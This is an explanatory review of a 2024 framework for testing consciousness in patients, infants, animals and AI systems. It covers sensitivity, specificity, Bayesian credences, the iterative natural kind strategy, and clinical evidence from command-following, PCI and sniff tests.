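# Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond: the framework of Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues

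## What a consciousness test is and how tests differ

A test for consciousness is a procedure that helps to decide whether a person, an animal or an artificial system has subjective experience. Doctors face that question with patients who stay unresponsive after a brain injury, and researchers face it with newborns, octopuses and AI systems. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, a review published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in May 2024, proposes a common framework for building such tests and deciding how far to trust them. Tim Bayne, a philosopher at Monash University, wrote it with the neuroscientists Anil Seth of the University of Sussex and Marcello Massimini of Milan, and ten other colleagues. All thirteen belong to a program on brain, mind and consciousness at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

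Nearly everyone accepts that healthy, awake adult humans are conscious, and because these people can report their experience, they serve as the field's consensus cases. Researchers disagree about when consciousness begins in human development and how much of it remains during sleep, anesthesia or epileptic seizures. They also disagree about disorders of consciousness, which can follow severe brain injury. These include unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which patients have periods of wakefulness but show no behavior that suggests awareness, and the minimally conscious state, in which patients show clear but unstable signs of awareness. Researchers also disagree about other animals, AI systems, neural organoids (clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells) and xenobots (synthetic organisms built from animal cells).

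Bayne and colleagues want tests that reach these cases for scientific as well as practical reasons. Human experience may be a small and unusual part of what is possible, in which case a theory of consciousness based only on humans could be as skewed as a theory of the elements based only on copper. They concluded that most existing tests are of limited use and that many of the populations that most need a test have none. Little had changed by October 2025, when *Consciousness science*, by three of the thirteen (Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Seth), still listed a test for consciousness as a key future development.

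### What a C-test should detect

A consciousness test, or C-test, is a procedure whose result should raise or lower confidence that a system is phenomenally conscious. A system is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The result need not be conclusive. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, stress that the uncertainty is in the investigator's beliefs. A credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 0.6 that a patient is conscious does not mean that the patient is 0.6 conscious.

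Consciousness in this sense differs from intelligence. Bayne and colleagues accept that a C-test may look for a capacity that goes along with consciousness, such as attention or a form of learning, but only as a means of detecting consciousness. Negro and Mudrik compare this to inferring a fire from smoke. The inference can fail in both directions. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, and they dispute whether people experience more than they can access. If people do, a test that relies on access will miss some experience. In machines the worry is a false positive, since AI can carry out complicated functions with, as far as anyone can tell, no experience.

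A C-test in the 2024 framework also concerns whether a system is conscious at the time of the test. A person under deep anesthesia may have no experience during the operation but still has the capacity for consciousness. Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, calls a test that predicts which systems can be conscious a Which-Test, and one that predicts when a system is conscious a When-Test. A system that fails a C-test might still be conscious under other conditions, so the result doesn't settle public arguments about fish or AI, which are mostly about capacity.

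Finally, a test can show that a system is conscious without showing what it is conscious of. Negro and Mudrik liken a C-test to checking whether a car's engine is on, whichever driving mode the car is in. Many tests nonetheless rely on detecting a particular experience. If researchers can show that a patient consciously smells something, then the patient is conscious. But general evidence that a patient is conscious does not show whether the patient is in pain.

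Bayne and colleagues give seven examples, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Command-following test: a patient in a brain scanner hears an instruction to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and passes if the brain activity resembles that of healthy people doing the same.
- Narrative comprehension test: a patient watches or hears a piece of a film, and passes if the brain activity points to the kind of processing that healthy viewers show.
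- Sniff test: clinicians present pleasant and unpleasant odors and measure how the patient's sniffing changes.
- Perturbational complexity index (PCI): a magnetic pulse disturbs the brain, and electrodes on the scalp measure how complex the electrical response is.
- Global effect test: the brain reacts when a series of sounds breaks a pattern that held across the earlier series.
- Unlimited associative learning test: an animal learns flexible, reversible links between new compound stimuli, even with a gap in time between the events.
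- AI consciousness test: an AI system that its developers have isolated spontaneously uses concepts about inner experience.

Scientists devised the first five tests for patients. Some of the thirteen authors are reviewing their own work. Adrian Owen led the 2006 study that introduced the command-following test, and Massimini, who helped develop the PCI, declared that he co-founded and holds shares in the company Intrinsic Powers. The list includes few tests for animals. In a published reply, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch objected that the list omits virtually every test in current use in animal research. They also argued that unlimited associative learning is a theory about a package of abilities and their shared mechanism rather than a single test.

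### Four dimensions

The framework classifies tests along four dimensions: target population, specificity, sensitivity and rational confidence. Tests of command following in unresponsive patients illustrate all four.

A test's target population is the range of systems to which it applies. The strongest conceivable test would apply to any system. Bayne discussed something like a thermometer for consciousness in an interview for the podcast Many Minds (2024), but he and his co-authors think that a universal test may be unattainable and expect a set of narrower ones. The command-following test needs a subject who understands language and a brain whose activity researchers can compare with that of healthy people, so it suits adult patients but not newborns. Researchers already disagree about where to draw these boundaries. Bayne and colleagues published a chart of which tests might apply to which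 populations, and Brown and colleagues asked why it treats the PCI as potentially applicable to xenobots and AI but not to birds. The question is fair because the chart comes without a stated rationale for its entries.

Specificity is the share of non-conscious systems in a population that fail the test, so a highly specific test produces few false positives. In human patients, command following probably has high specificity, and clinicians already use it as one of the criteria for diagnosing the minimally conscious state. Possible false positives are rare. Some people follow commands during absence seizures, in which they seem to lose awareness briefly, but it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious, and they make only overlearned movements such as walking or clenching a fist. Birch (2023), in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, adds some evidence that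 the brains of sleeping people respond to spoken commands during periods when they later report having been unconscious. He still concludes that a response raises the probability of consciousness, because it is more likely in a conscious patient than in an unconscious one.

A test's sensitivity is the share of conscious systems in a population that pass it. Command following does much worse on this measure. A conscious patient may not hear or understand the instruction. Birch lists sedation and deficits of attention and memory as further causes of failure. A patient may also be conscious in something like the way a dreamer is, and dreamers generally do not follow instructions.

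A test's sensitivity and specificity both depend on the population being tested. Sensitivity depends on how many of the conscious members have the other things that a pass requires, such as hearing and language. Specificity depends on how many of the non-conscious members can produce the same result in some other way. Few unconscious patients with brain injuries can do so, but an AI system trained to follow instructions may well be able to, so the same test could be highly sensitive in AI systems and have very poor specificity. Even in ordinary medicine, a test's accuracy varies with the setting and with patients' age and sex, as *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* notes, and moving from patients to AI systems is a much larger change.

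Rational confidence is how well justified the estimates of a test's sensitivity and specificity are, whether those estimates are high or low. Researchers might estimate a test's specificity at 0.95 on the basis of years of converging evidence, or on the basis of a hunch. The highest level of rational confidence is the confidence people have in ordinary judgments about whether another adult is conscious. Bayne and colleagues doubt that any test for populations very unlike us will reach that level soon. Researchers can raise confidence in a test by validating it, which is hard because nobody has an independent way to check who is conscious.

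### From a result to a credence

These quantities determine how much a result should change someone's mind. Bayne and colleagues recommend Bayesian reasoning for interpreting results, while admitting that well-specified starting probabilities are difficult to come by. They do not write out the arithmetic, but it is standard in medical diagnosis:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if the system is conscious than if it is not. As *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* sets out for medical tests in general, it takes two forms:

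- for a pass: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- for a fail: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

In an invented example, a doctor starts with a credence of 0.30 that an unresponsive patient is conscious, and the command-following test has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95 in such patients. The prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If the patient passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, the posterior odds are about 3.43, and the credence rises to about 0.77. If the patient fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, and the credence drops only to about 0.21. A fail is much weaker evidence than a pass because 60% of conscious patients also fail.

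Negro and Mudrik caution that in many cases a fail should not necessarily lower the credence. Under the formula, a fail leaves the credence unchanged only when its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. For example, suppose the doctor learns that the patient is deaf and the instructions were spoken. No deaf patient passes, conscious or not, so sensitivity is 0, specificity is 1, and the credence stays at 0.30. In most other cases, a fail should lower the credence slightly.

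By the same arithmetic, even a weak test can be worth running. A pass raises the credence whenever conscious systems pass more often than non-conscious ones, that is, whenever sensitivity is greater than 1 − specificity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.5, and the doctor's credence rises from 0.30 to 0.39. Because even a small increase like this is evidence of consciousness, Bayne and colleagues are willing to call tests of fairly low specificity C-tests.

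The credence after a pass also depends on rational confidence in the test. Suppose the evidence for the specificity of 0.95 is poor and the true figure could be as low as 0.80. The likelihood ratio for a pass would then be 2 instead of 8, and the credence after a pass would be 0.46. The doctor could say only that the credence should be between 0.46 and 0.77. Birch also warns against "dogmatic" priors. With a likelihood ratio of 8, a doctor who starts at 0.001 would still end up below 0.01, however open-minded the procedure looks.

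In real cases, the doctor also has to infer from noisy brain recordings whether the patient passed. Birch uses "foreground uncertainty" for doubt about whether the patient responded at all, and "background uncertainty" for doubt about whether a response indicates consciousness. The example covers only background uncertainty, so a full calculation would usually give a less dramatic result.

### Validity and moral stakes

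Bayne and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from cognitive science. Construct validity is whether a test measures consciousness itself rather than something related to it. Command following, for example, might track language comprehension or the ability to report, and ruling that out is especially hard when the target is experience. Content validity is whether the test covers every aspect of the target, including which experiences the system is having. Someone who only wants to know whether a patient is conscious mostly doesn't need it. Criterion validity is how well the test predicts relevant outcomes. Recovery is an obvious outcome for patients, but the equivalent for an infant, an octopus or an AI system is much less clear. Face validity is whether the test agrees with ordinary judgment. A test that classifies spoons as conscious and dogs as not conscious has a problem, although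 people's intuitions differ, and nobody has settled whose should count or how much.

How much validation a test needs is partly a moral question, because many philosophers hold that being conscious gives an entity moral status, meaning that its interests matter in their own right. A popular view is that only a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad confers this status, though a minority hold that any experience is enough. Someone who holds the popular view will want tests for pain and pleasure before tests for consciousness in general. Bayne and colleagues point out that the moral stakes may also affect how strictly to validate a test and where to set the threshold for statistical significance. Animal advocates, for example, might accept a poorly validated test or put sensitivity ahead of specificity as a precaution, because they think overlooking a conscious being is worse than wrongly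 identifying one.

Even for patients, missing consciousness is not clearly a worse error than wrongly detecting it. Researchers in this area mostly fear missing a responsive patient, and Birch thinks that fear is reasonable, but a false positive also does harm. It can give a family false hope and keep them from withdrawing treatment during the short period when a quick death is still legally possible. In the United States, courts are also far less likely to approve withdrawal once a patient has a diagnosis of minimal consciousness. Some families would take a positive result as a sign of recovery and others as a sign of suffering, so Birch wants families to have a say in how the two errors are weighed, guided by what the patient would have valued.

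## How a test can be validated without an independent check

Measuring a test's error rates seems to require knowing who is conscious. Researchers need a group they know is conscious to estimate sensitivity, and a group they know is not conscious to estimate specificity. Doctors can usually compare a new test for a disease with something more reliable, such as a biopsy. Nobody has an equivalent for consciousness, and Bayne and colleagues note that if anyone did, the new tests would be unnecessary.

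Everyday judgment can expose a test that gets the easy cases wrong, but relying on it for harder cases is circular. Negro and Mudrik discuss the philosopher Liz Irvine's argument against a test of whether an animal will put up with something harmful for a reward. The roundworm *C. elegans* passes the test, but Irvine thinks the worm is too simple to be conscious and concludes that the test is invalid. She may be right about the worm, but her argument uses a belief about which animals are conscious to judge tests that were supposed to inform such beliefs.

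### Borrowing from accepted tests or from theories

One way around the problem is to argue that a new test is a variant of an accepted one, which Bayne and colleagues call redeployment. Clinicians already accept that a patient who moves on request is probably conscious. A patient who imagines playing tennis on request is doing much the same thing without the movement, so that should count too. This is a good argument for adult patients, but it can't justify using a test outside the population in which the original test is already accepted. It also relies on existing practice without giving a reason to think that following commands is evidence of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues add that it is unclear whether anyone needs such a reason, which seems fair for adult patients.

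Someone could justify a command-following test by defining consciousness so that anything that reliably follows commands has it. Bayne and Shea examine a more careful version of this move in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, a longer defense of their approach. In 2017, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues proposed that instead of asking whether a system is conscious, we ask whether information is available throughout the system and whether the system monitors its own processing. Both are easier to measure than experience. Bayne and Shea object that this may just change the subject. Scientists were right to split the old notion of heat into heat and temperature because the two together accounted for everything the old notion covered, but nobody has shown that these two properties do this for consciousness.

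Researchers can also derive a test from a theory of consciousness. The global effect test draws support from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. The PCI was inspired by integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a particular kind of cause-and-effect structure. Unlike redeployment, a good theory could justify overruling everyday judgment.

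Researchers take at least 22 theories of consciousness seriously, and the number is growing. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, cite a review that found 29 theories in the literature from 2007 to 2017, each with its own working conception of consciousness. They see no prospect of the theories converging. Researchers could combine tests and weight each one by the support for the theory behind it, but people who reject a theory would still have no reason to trust a test based on it.

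Most theories also concern adult humans. Global workspace theory describes the human workspace in detail, but it does not yet specify what would count as a workspace in an octopus, for example, how many systems would have to receive the information. Its guidance is therefore least certain for the populations in which people most want a test.

Another problem is circularity. To check a theory, researchers need to know whether its predictions about who is conscious are correct, and they seem to need tests to find that out. McKilliam (2024), in *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science*, asks how anyone could choose between theories without already knowing which systems are conscious. Researchers could check theories against healthy adults only, but they would then have to justify extending the theory they chose to everyone else. Bayne and colleagues prefer to accept the circularity and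 use tests and theories to correct each other over time.

### Consciousness as a natural kind

Their own proposal, the iterative natural kind strategy, starts by assuming that consciousness is a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature. Gold is the standard example. People first picked it out by its color and softness, then discovered that its atoms have 79 protons, which explains both properties. They can now identify gold by its atoms even when it looks like something else.

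Bayne and Shea illustrate the method with hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed it from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. By studying which signs occurred together, investigators distinguished a form that spread in outbreaks from one with a longer incubation period, which they later linked to blood transfusions. They then found the viruses responsible. Doctors still use the old signs as a rough guide, but a virus test can override them.

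To apply the method to consciousness, researchers start with many rough signs of it, including verbal report, deliberate action and certain kinds of learning. They examine which signs come and go together, look for an explanation of the pattern, use it to add, drop or correct signs, and then repeat the process. Because report is only one of the signs, a new measure could show that it had been misleading. That would be impossible if researchers simply looked for a brain measure that correlates with report, because report would then be the permanent standard.

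Bayne and colleagues compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by feel, and they relied on those judgments when they built the first thermometers. Today we can use a thermometer to correct someone who says that a room is cold, but its readings still match the plainest judgments, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice. The analogy is a good answer to the objection that a test can never be better than the intuitions behind it. It is less reassuring about new populations, because a new thermometer can be checked in melting ice wherever it will be used, but researchers have no octopus that everyone agrees is conscious on which to check a test for octopuses.

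The assumption that consciousness is a natural kind is weaker than it may sound. Bayne and Shea define a natural kind as any set of natural properties that cluster together more than chance would predict, for a single reason. The reason might be a type of information processing, a feature of neurons or a shared evolutionary history. The strategy is compatible with some forms of dualism, the view that experience is not physical, as long as experience reliably accompanies some physical kind. It also allows for borderline cases, where there is no definite answer about whether a system is conscious.

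### From one population to the next

Bayne and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a schematic diagram of five imaginary tests, T1 to T5. The credences in the diagram represent how likely each test is to detect consciousness in a given population.

At stage 1, researchers run T1 to T4 in the consensus population, where they can compare the results with what people report. All four tests agree closely, so each gets a fairly high credence. But agreement is informative only if some people fail the tests, and Negro and Mudrik suggest using anesthesia to supply the unconscious cases. Since researchers disagree about how much experience remains under anesthesia, estimates of specificity are less well supported than estimates of sensitivity, even in healthy adults.

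At stage 2, researchers use the credences from stage 1 as the starting point for three neighboring populations, P2 to P4. They also add T5, which they could not use in healthy adults. The tests agree less well than at stage 1. In P2, T1, T2 and T4 agree with one another, but T1 no longer agrees with T3, and T5 agrees with no other test. T2, T3 and T4 correlate strongly in P3, as do T1, T2 and T4 in P4. T2 and T4 agree with each other in every population.

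At stage 3, researchers revise their credence in each test for P2 to P4, and the revised credences become the starting point for more distant populations. They also revise their credence in the tests for healthy adults, which ordinary extrapolation does not do. For example, if T1 and T3 agree in healthy adults but disagree in P2, one of them may have been tracking something that merely accompanies consciousness in healthy adults.

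The strategy gives the consensus population priority, but researchers can try a test on other populations before they finish validating it there. *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) defends this priority with an example from sleep research. Scientists associate rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience only because people woke up and described their dreams. Without those reports, similar sleep in an animal would be no evidence of dreaming.

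The diagram gives no rule for how much a given correlation should change a credence, or how much of that credence should carry over to a less familiar population. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, a preprint that builds on the strategy, identifies the same gap. It proposes that researchers state how similar two populations are in various respects and feed those judgments into a statistical model that infers a hidden property from the test results. This would make the assumptions easier to criticize, but researchers would still have to choose them. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that a newborn baby is closer to the consensus population than an adult octopus is on some measures and further away on others.

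### When tests disagree

Suppose a patient follows a command to imagine playing tennis but shows no sign of understanding a film. Bayne and colleagues advise asking first whether the failed test suited the patient. If it did not, the failure is uninformative, as when a deaf patient fails a test with spoken instructions. If it did, the doctor has to decide whether it is more likely that the pass is a false positive or that the failure is a false negative.

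In the earlier invented example, the doctor's credence that the patient was conscious was 0.30, and passing the command-following test (T1, with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95) raised it to about 0.77. Suppose the patient then fails a film test, T2, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. The likelihood ratio for failing is 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44. This lowers the odds from 3.43 to about 1.52, or a credence of about 0.60. The patient is still more likely to be conscious than not, because T1 rarely produces false positives and T2 misses 40% of conscious patients.

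Disagreements also provide information about the tests. With these figures, about 8% of patients should pass T1 and fail T2. If a large study found 14%, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently, so that among patients who are conscious, and among those who are not, the result of T1 does not help predict the result of T2. Bayne and colleagues recommend using different kinds of tests because they are less likely to fail for the same reasons. But these two tests both depend on attention, and usually on hearing and language. A conscious patient who passes T1 has these abilities and so should be more likely than the average conscious patient to pass T2. If the chance is 75% instead of 60%, the likelihood ratio for failing T2 drops to 0.25 / 0.90, and the credence falls to about 0.49. Shared false positives would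 raise the credence. If half of the non-conscious patients who pass T1 would also pass T2, while conscious patients' errors remained independent, it would be about 0.73.

Shared errors matter even more when the tests agree. If the patient passes both tests and the errors are independent, the credence rises to about 0.95. But it stays at 0.77 if everyone who passes T1 would also pass T2, conscious or not, because the second pass then adds no evidence. Passing many tests can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems when the tests share errors.

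### Objections to the strategy

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that researchers disagree too much about the signs of consciousness for the method to get started, and that different starting points could lead to different conclusions. Bayne and Shea reply that nearly everyone accepts report, intentional behavior and episodic memory (memory of particular events) as signs. They also expect groups with different starting points to converge as they add more signs, if there is a single kind to find. They add that researchers attend the same conferences and publish in the same journals, but this is weak evidence of common ground, because much of the apparent agreement may be only verbal, as Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues suspect. Still, the method needs agreement about signs rather than definitions, and even Phillips accepts that report is fairly uncontroversial evidence for consciousness. Researchers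 still disagree about how to interpret the absence of report, which is the question for most of the populations of interest.

A more philosophical objection is that "consciousness" is the wrong sort of concept to pick out a natural kind. When people talk about the feeling of pain, they mean the feeling itself, not some hidden kind that might underlie it. Bayne and Shea answer that the feeling could still turn out to be a natural kind, whatever people mean by the word. Other philosophers hold that having an experience reveals its essential nature. Bayne and Shea grant that a person in pain knows what the pain is like, but they see no reason to think this means pain can't be a natural kind. These replies seem to achieve their limited aim, which is to show that consciousness could be a natural kind.

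Whether consciousness is a single natural kind is an empirical question, and the history of hepatitis supports the idea less than Bayne and Shea suggest. Investigators who looked for the cause of a single illness found several viruses. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues describe two proposals on which consciousness, even in humans, could also depend on several mechanisms. The first is that separate brain mechanisms for emotions, thoughts and perceptions jointly create experience. The second is that several mechanisms can each produce a conscious state independently. Neither proposal is well developed, but if either is correct, tests for different mechanisms might disagree without any of them being wrong.

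Bayne and colleagues regard a related possibility, multiple realization, as perhaps the most pressing objection. Consciousness in humans might depend on one natural kind and consciousness in other systems on a different one. A method that begins with human signs would then find human-like experience and miss the rest. They offer three replies:

- Anyone who thinks the nature of consciousness is a matter for empirical discovery has to start from agreed cases and work outward.
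- No evidence yet shows that consciousness involves more than one kind.
- Measures of brain complexity already work across many different human conditions, including sleep, anesthesia and coma, which suggests that the strategy is making progress.

The first reply is persuasive that there is no better place to start, but it doesn't show that the method will extend very far. The second is weak because a method that begins with humans is poorly suited to finding such evidence. The third concerns only humans, so it is little help in determining whether other systems are conscious in a different way.

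Bayne and Shea offer a better answer. They argue that understanding the mechanism can show which human features matter. Scientists long knew nitrogen only as a gas. Once they knew what nitrogen was, they could see that it was a gas only because of ordinary temperatures and pressures. Similarly, researchers might learn that a type of neuron matters in mammals only because it supports a certain kind of information processing, and then look for that processing in birds. Negro and Mudrik also want researchers to justify each extension by matching the structure of the two systems, using only properties that help explain consciousness or that consciousness helps explain. Bayne and Shea admit that none of this is guaranteed. Science might end up with a good test for mammals but little idea whether crustaceans are conscious.

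Finding the mechanism behind a cluster also requires theory. In *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues against McKilliam's version of the method that inferring the best explanation of a cluster is incompatible with staying neutral between theories. This objection applies less to Bayne and colleagues, because they never promised neutrality and expect theories and tests to develop together. But researchers will still face the disputes between rival theories when they try to explain why the tests agree.

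### What agreement can show

If several different tests agree across many conditions, they are probably tracking the same thing, but it is harder to show that this thing is experience. Brown and colleagues ask whether clinical tests such as the PCI track experience or functional states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which might occur with or without it. They still support the strategy's pragmatic advice to keep a doubtful test and study how its results cluster with those of other tests.

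That advice works well for wakefulness, because people who wake from a dream can describe what they experienced while asleep. If people pass a test while dreaming and fail it in dreamless sleep, the test is not just detecting whether they are awake.

It works much less well for access consciousness. Researchers identify the consensus cases by report, and even a dream report depends on the dreamer having access to the dream on waking. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 50 have experiences they can access, 20 have experiences they cannot access, and 30 have no experience. Several tests that perfectly detect access would agree about every patient. They would appear to have a sensitivity of 1, but their true sensitivity would be 50 out of 70, or about 0.71, and researchers could not detect the difference from the results.

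More rounds of testing might not help. Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, describes a case in which consciousness resembles jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. One kind of conscious process comes with access and produces all the accepted signs, while the other can occur without access and produces signs that researchers have wrongly rejected. Researchers using this method add new signs by studying the kind they have already found, so they would never find the other.

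Researchers could well reject a genuine sign of consciousness. In one experiment, a word such as "hospital" appears briefly, and the participant must then complete "hos-" with any word except that one. Psychologists usually take the answer "hospital" as a sign that the participant did not consciously see the word. But participants make this mistake less often when they can earn money, so some of them may have seen the word but lacked confidence.

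A defender could include the doubtful signs from the start, so that both clusters show up, but researchers would then have to decide which cluster was experience. Taylor describes such a disagreement between Shea and Phillips. If one process occurs without access and another comes with it, Shea would identify the first with consciousness and the second with access to it. Phillips replies that the first could just as well be unconscious processing that has the potential to become conscious, and the same correlations fit both views.

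Agreement among tests can therefore rule out some of the other things they might be detecting instead of experience, including wakefulness and outward responsiveness, but on present evidence it can't rule out access. McKilliam had presented natural kind reasoning as an alternative to testing theories, but his *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that it isn't clear that either approach can solve the field's methodological problem. The doubt about access makes little practical difference for an adult patient who passes several different tests, because in humans access is good evidence of experience. It matters more for a patient who fails them all, because any experience without access would go undetected.

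## What the tests have shown in patients, infants and animals

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from adults with severe brain injuries. Researchers can compare their brain activity with that of healthy volunteers, and some patients later recover enough to show that they are conscious. There is less evidence from infants, fetuses and animals, and it is harder to interpret.

### Command following

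*Detecting awareness in the vegetative state* (2006), the first command-following study, tested one patient, a 23-year-old woman. Owen and colleagues scanned her five months after a traffic accident. Her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, the older name for unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. When the researchers gave her the tennis and walking instructions, her brain activity looked like that of healthy volunteers.

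According to *The Psychologist*, the neurologist Lionel Naccache warned against generalizing from her case because she had relatively few brain lesions. He also asked why a conscious patient with undamaged motor pathways did not move. Another worry was that the words alone had triggered the brain activity. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) used additional data to argue that such normal patterns could not have occurred automatically. A 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues, *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, gave stronger evidence for their view. Five of its 54 patients passed, and one of the five used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions. Such answers are hard to explain as automatic reactions to words, because the questions don't mention tennis.

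The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). Six centers tested 353 adults with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) passed. These 241 included 101 minimally conscious patients who showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the other 140, who were in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) passed.

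The other 112 patients could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, and 69 of them (62%) failed. Sensitivity was only about 0.38 in these clearly conscious patients, and it could be lower in patients with worse injuries. Bodien and colleagues note that the tasks require minutes of sustained attention and that patients fluctuate. Of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 passed. If sensitivity were also 0.38 in this group and there were no false positives, about 73 of them would have been conscious. Nobody knows whether the figure carries over, but the calculation illustrates why a fail is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

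Testing with both MRI and EEG seems to help. Among the patients who could respond, 58% of those who had both tests passed at least one, compared with 26% of those who had only one test. But some of this difference probably comes from which patients had both. Among the unresponsive patients, 18% of those who had only MRI passed, as did 13% of those who had only EEG. If the groups were alike, at most 31% of those who had both would be expected to pass at least one, but 46% did. The pass rate also varied from 2% to 45% between centers.

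The centers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives. A more direct check is to run an analysis on recordings from patients who received no command, where every pass is an error. According to *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, nobody had previously done this across published EEG methods, so Bodien and colleagues had no such error rates to draw on. If none of the 241 patients had followed the command, and MRI and EEG each wrongly passed 5% of those they tested, about 16 would still have passed. That is far fewer than the 60 who did pass, although the real number of false positives could be higher because some patients were given several tasks and needed to pass only one.

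MRI and EEG results barely agreed, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Low sensitivity explains part of this, because two tests that each miss most conscious patients will often miss different ones. But if half the patients were conscious, and each method had a sensitivity of 0.40, a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, the score would still be about 0.18. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuated or that the methods measure somewhat different things. If the methods do measure different things, that would be a problem for validating tests by their agreement, because these are two versions of the same test.

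### The perturbational complexity index

The PCI avoids many of these false negatives because the patient doesn't have to hear, understand or do anything. A coil held near the head delivers a magnetic pulse that excites a small area of the brain's surface, and electrodes record how activity spreads over the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers average the responses to many pulses and estimate which parts of the cortex responded at each moment. They write the result as a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each location and a column for each moment. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, then measures how much of the grid is repetition:

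PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns the algorithm finds and L is the number of cells in the grid. H corrects for the share of ones, p, and equals −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The PCI is low if the activity stays close to where the pulse landed. It is also low if the activity spreads widely but is the same everywhere, because a repetitive grid compresses well.

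Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, reported these values:

| Group | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep or under anesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Healthy, partly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
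| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralyzed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The vegetative and minimally conscious groups did not overlap, but the highest vegetative score was only 0.01 below the lowest minimally conscious one. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, which suggests that the index does not just detect wakefulness.

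A larger study by Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, comes closest to the procedure that Bayne and colleagues recommend. Its benchmark group was 150 healthy people and patients who could report whether they had been conscious. Some had been conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. This can happen under ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but still able to have experiences (*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*). A cut-off of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious and unconscious conditions without error. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same data, so the perfect accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic.

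Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored above it, as did 9 of the 43 vegetative patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reported similar results in a separate sample, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome scored above the cut-off.

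The test's sensitivity is impressive, but its specificity in patients depends on whether the nine high-scoring vegetative patients were conscious. If they were, and the other 34 vegetative patients were not, the test gave no false positives. If all 43 were unconscious, specificity was only 0.79, and the likelihood ratio for a pass was about 4.5. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that the nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behavior doesn't show. Casali had proposed measuring the PCI in vegetative patients who consistently pass a command-following test. This would be a useful check, because high scores would support both tests.

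The PCI also has practical limits. A pulse aimed at badly damaged tissue may produce no response, so Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, strongly recommend using a navigation system to aim the coil. Giacino and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence for US practice guidelines and concluded that no diagnostic procedure had moderate or strong support, and that the PCI could "possibly" distinguish minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones.

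### The sniff test and recovery

People usually inhale less through the nose when they smell an odor than when they breathe plain air, and the sniff test treats this reduction as a sign of consciousness. Like the PCI, the test does not require language. In *Olfactory sniffing signals consciousness in unresponsive patients with brain injuries* (2020), Anat Arzi and colleagues tested 43 patients repeatedly. Every unresponsive patient who had a sniff response later regained at least minimal consciousness.

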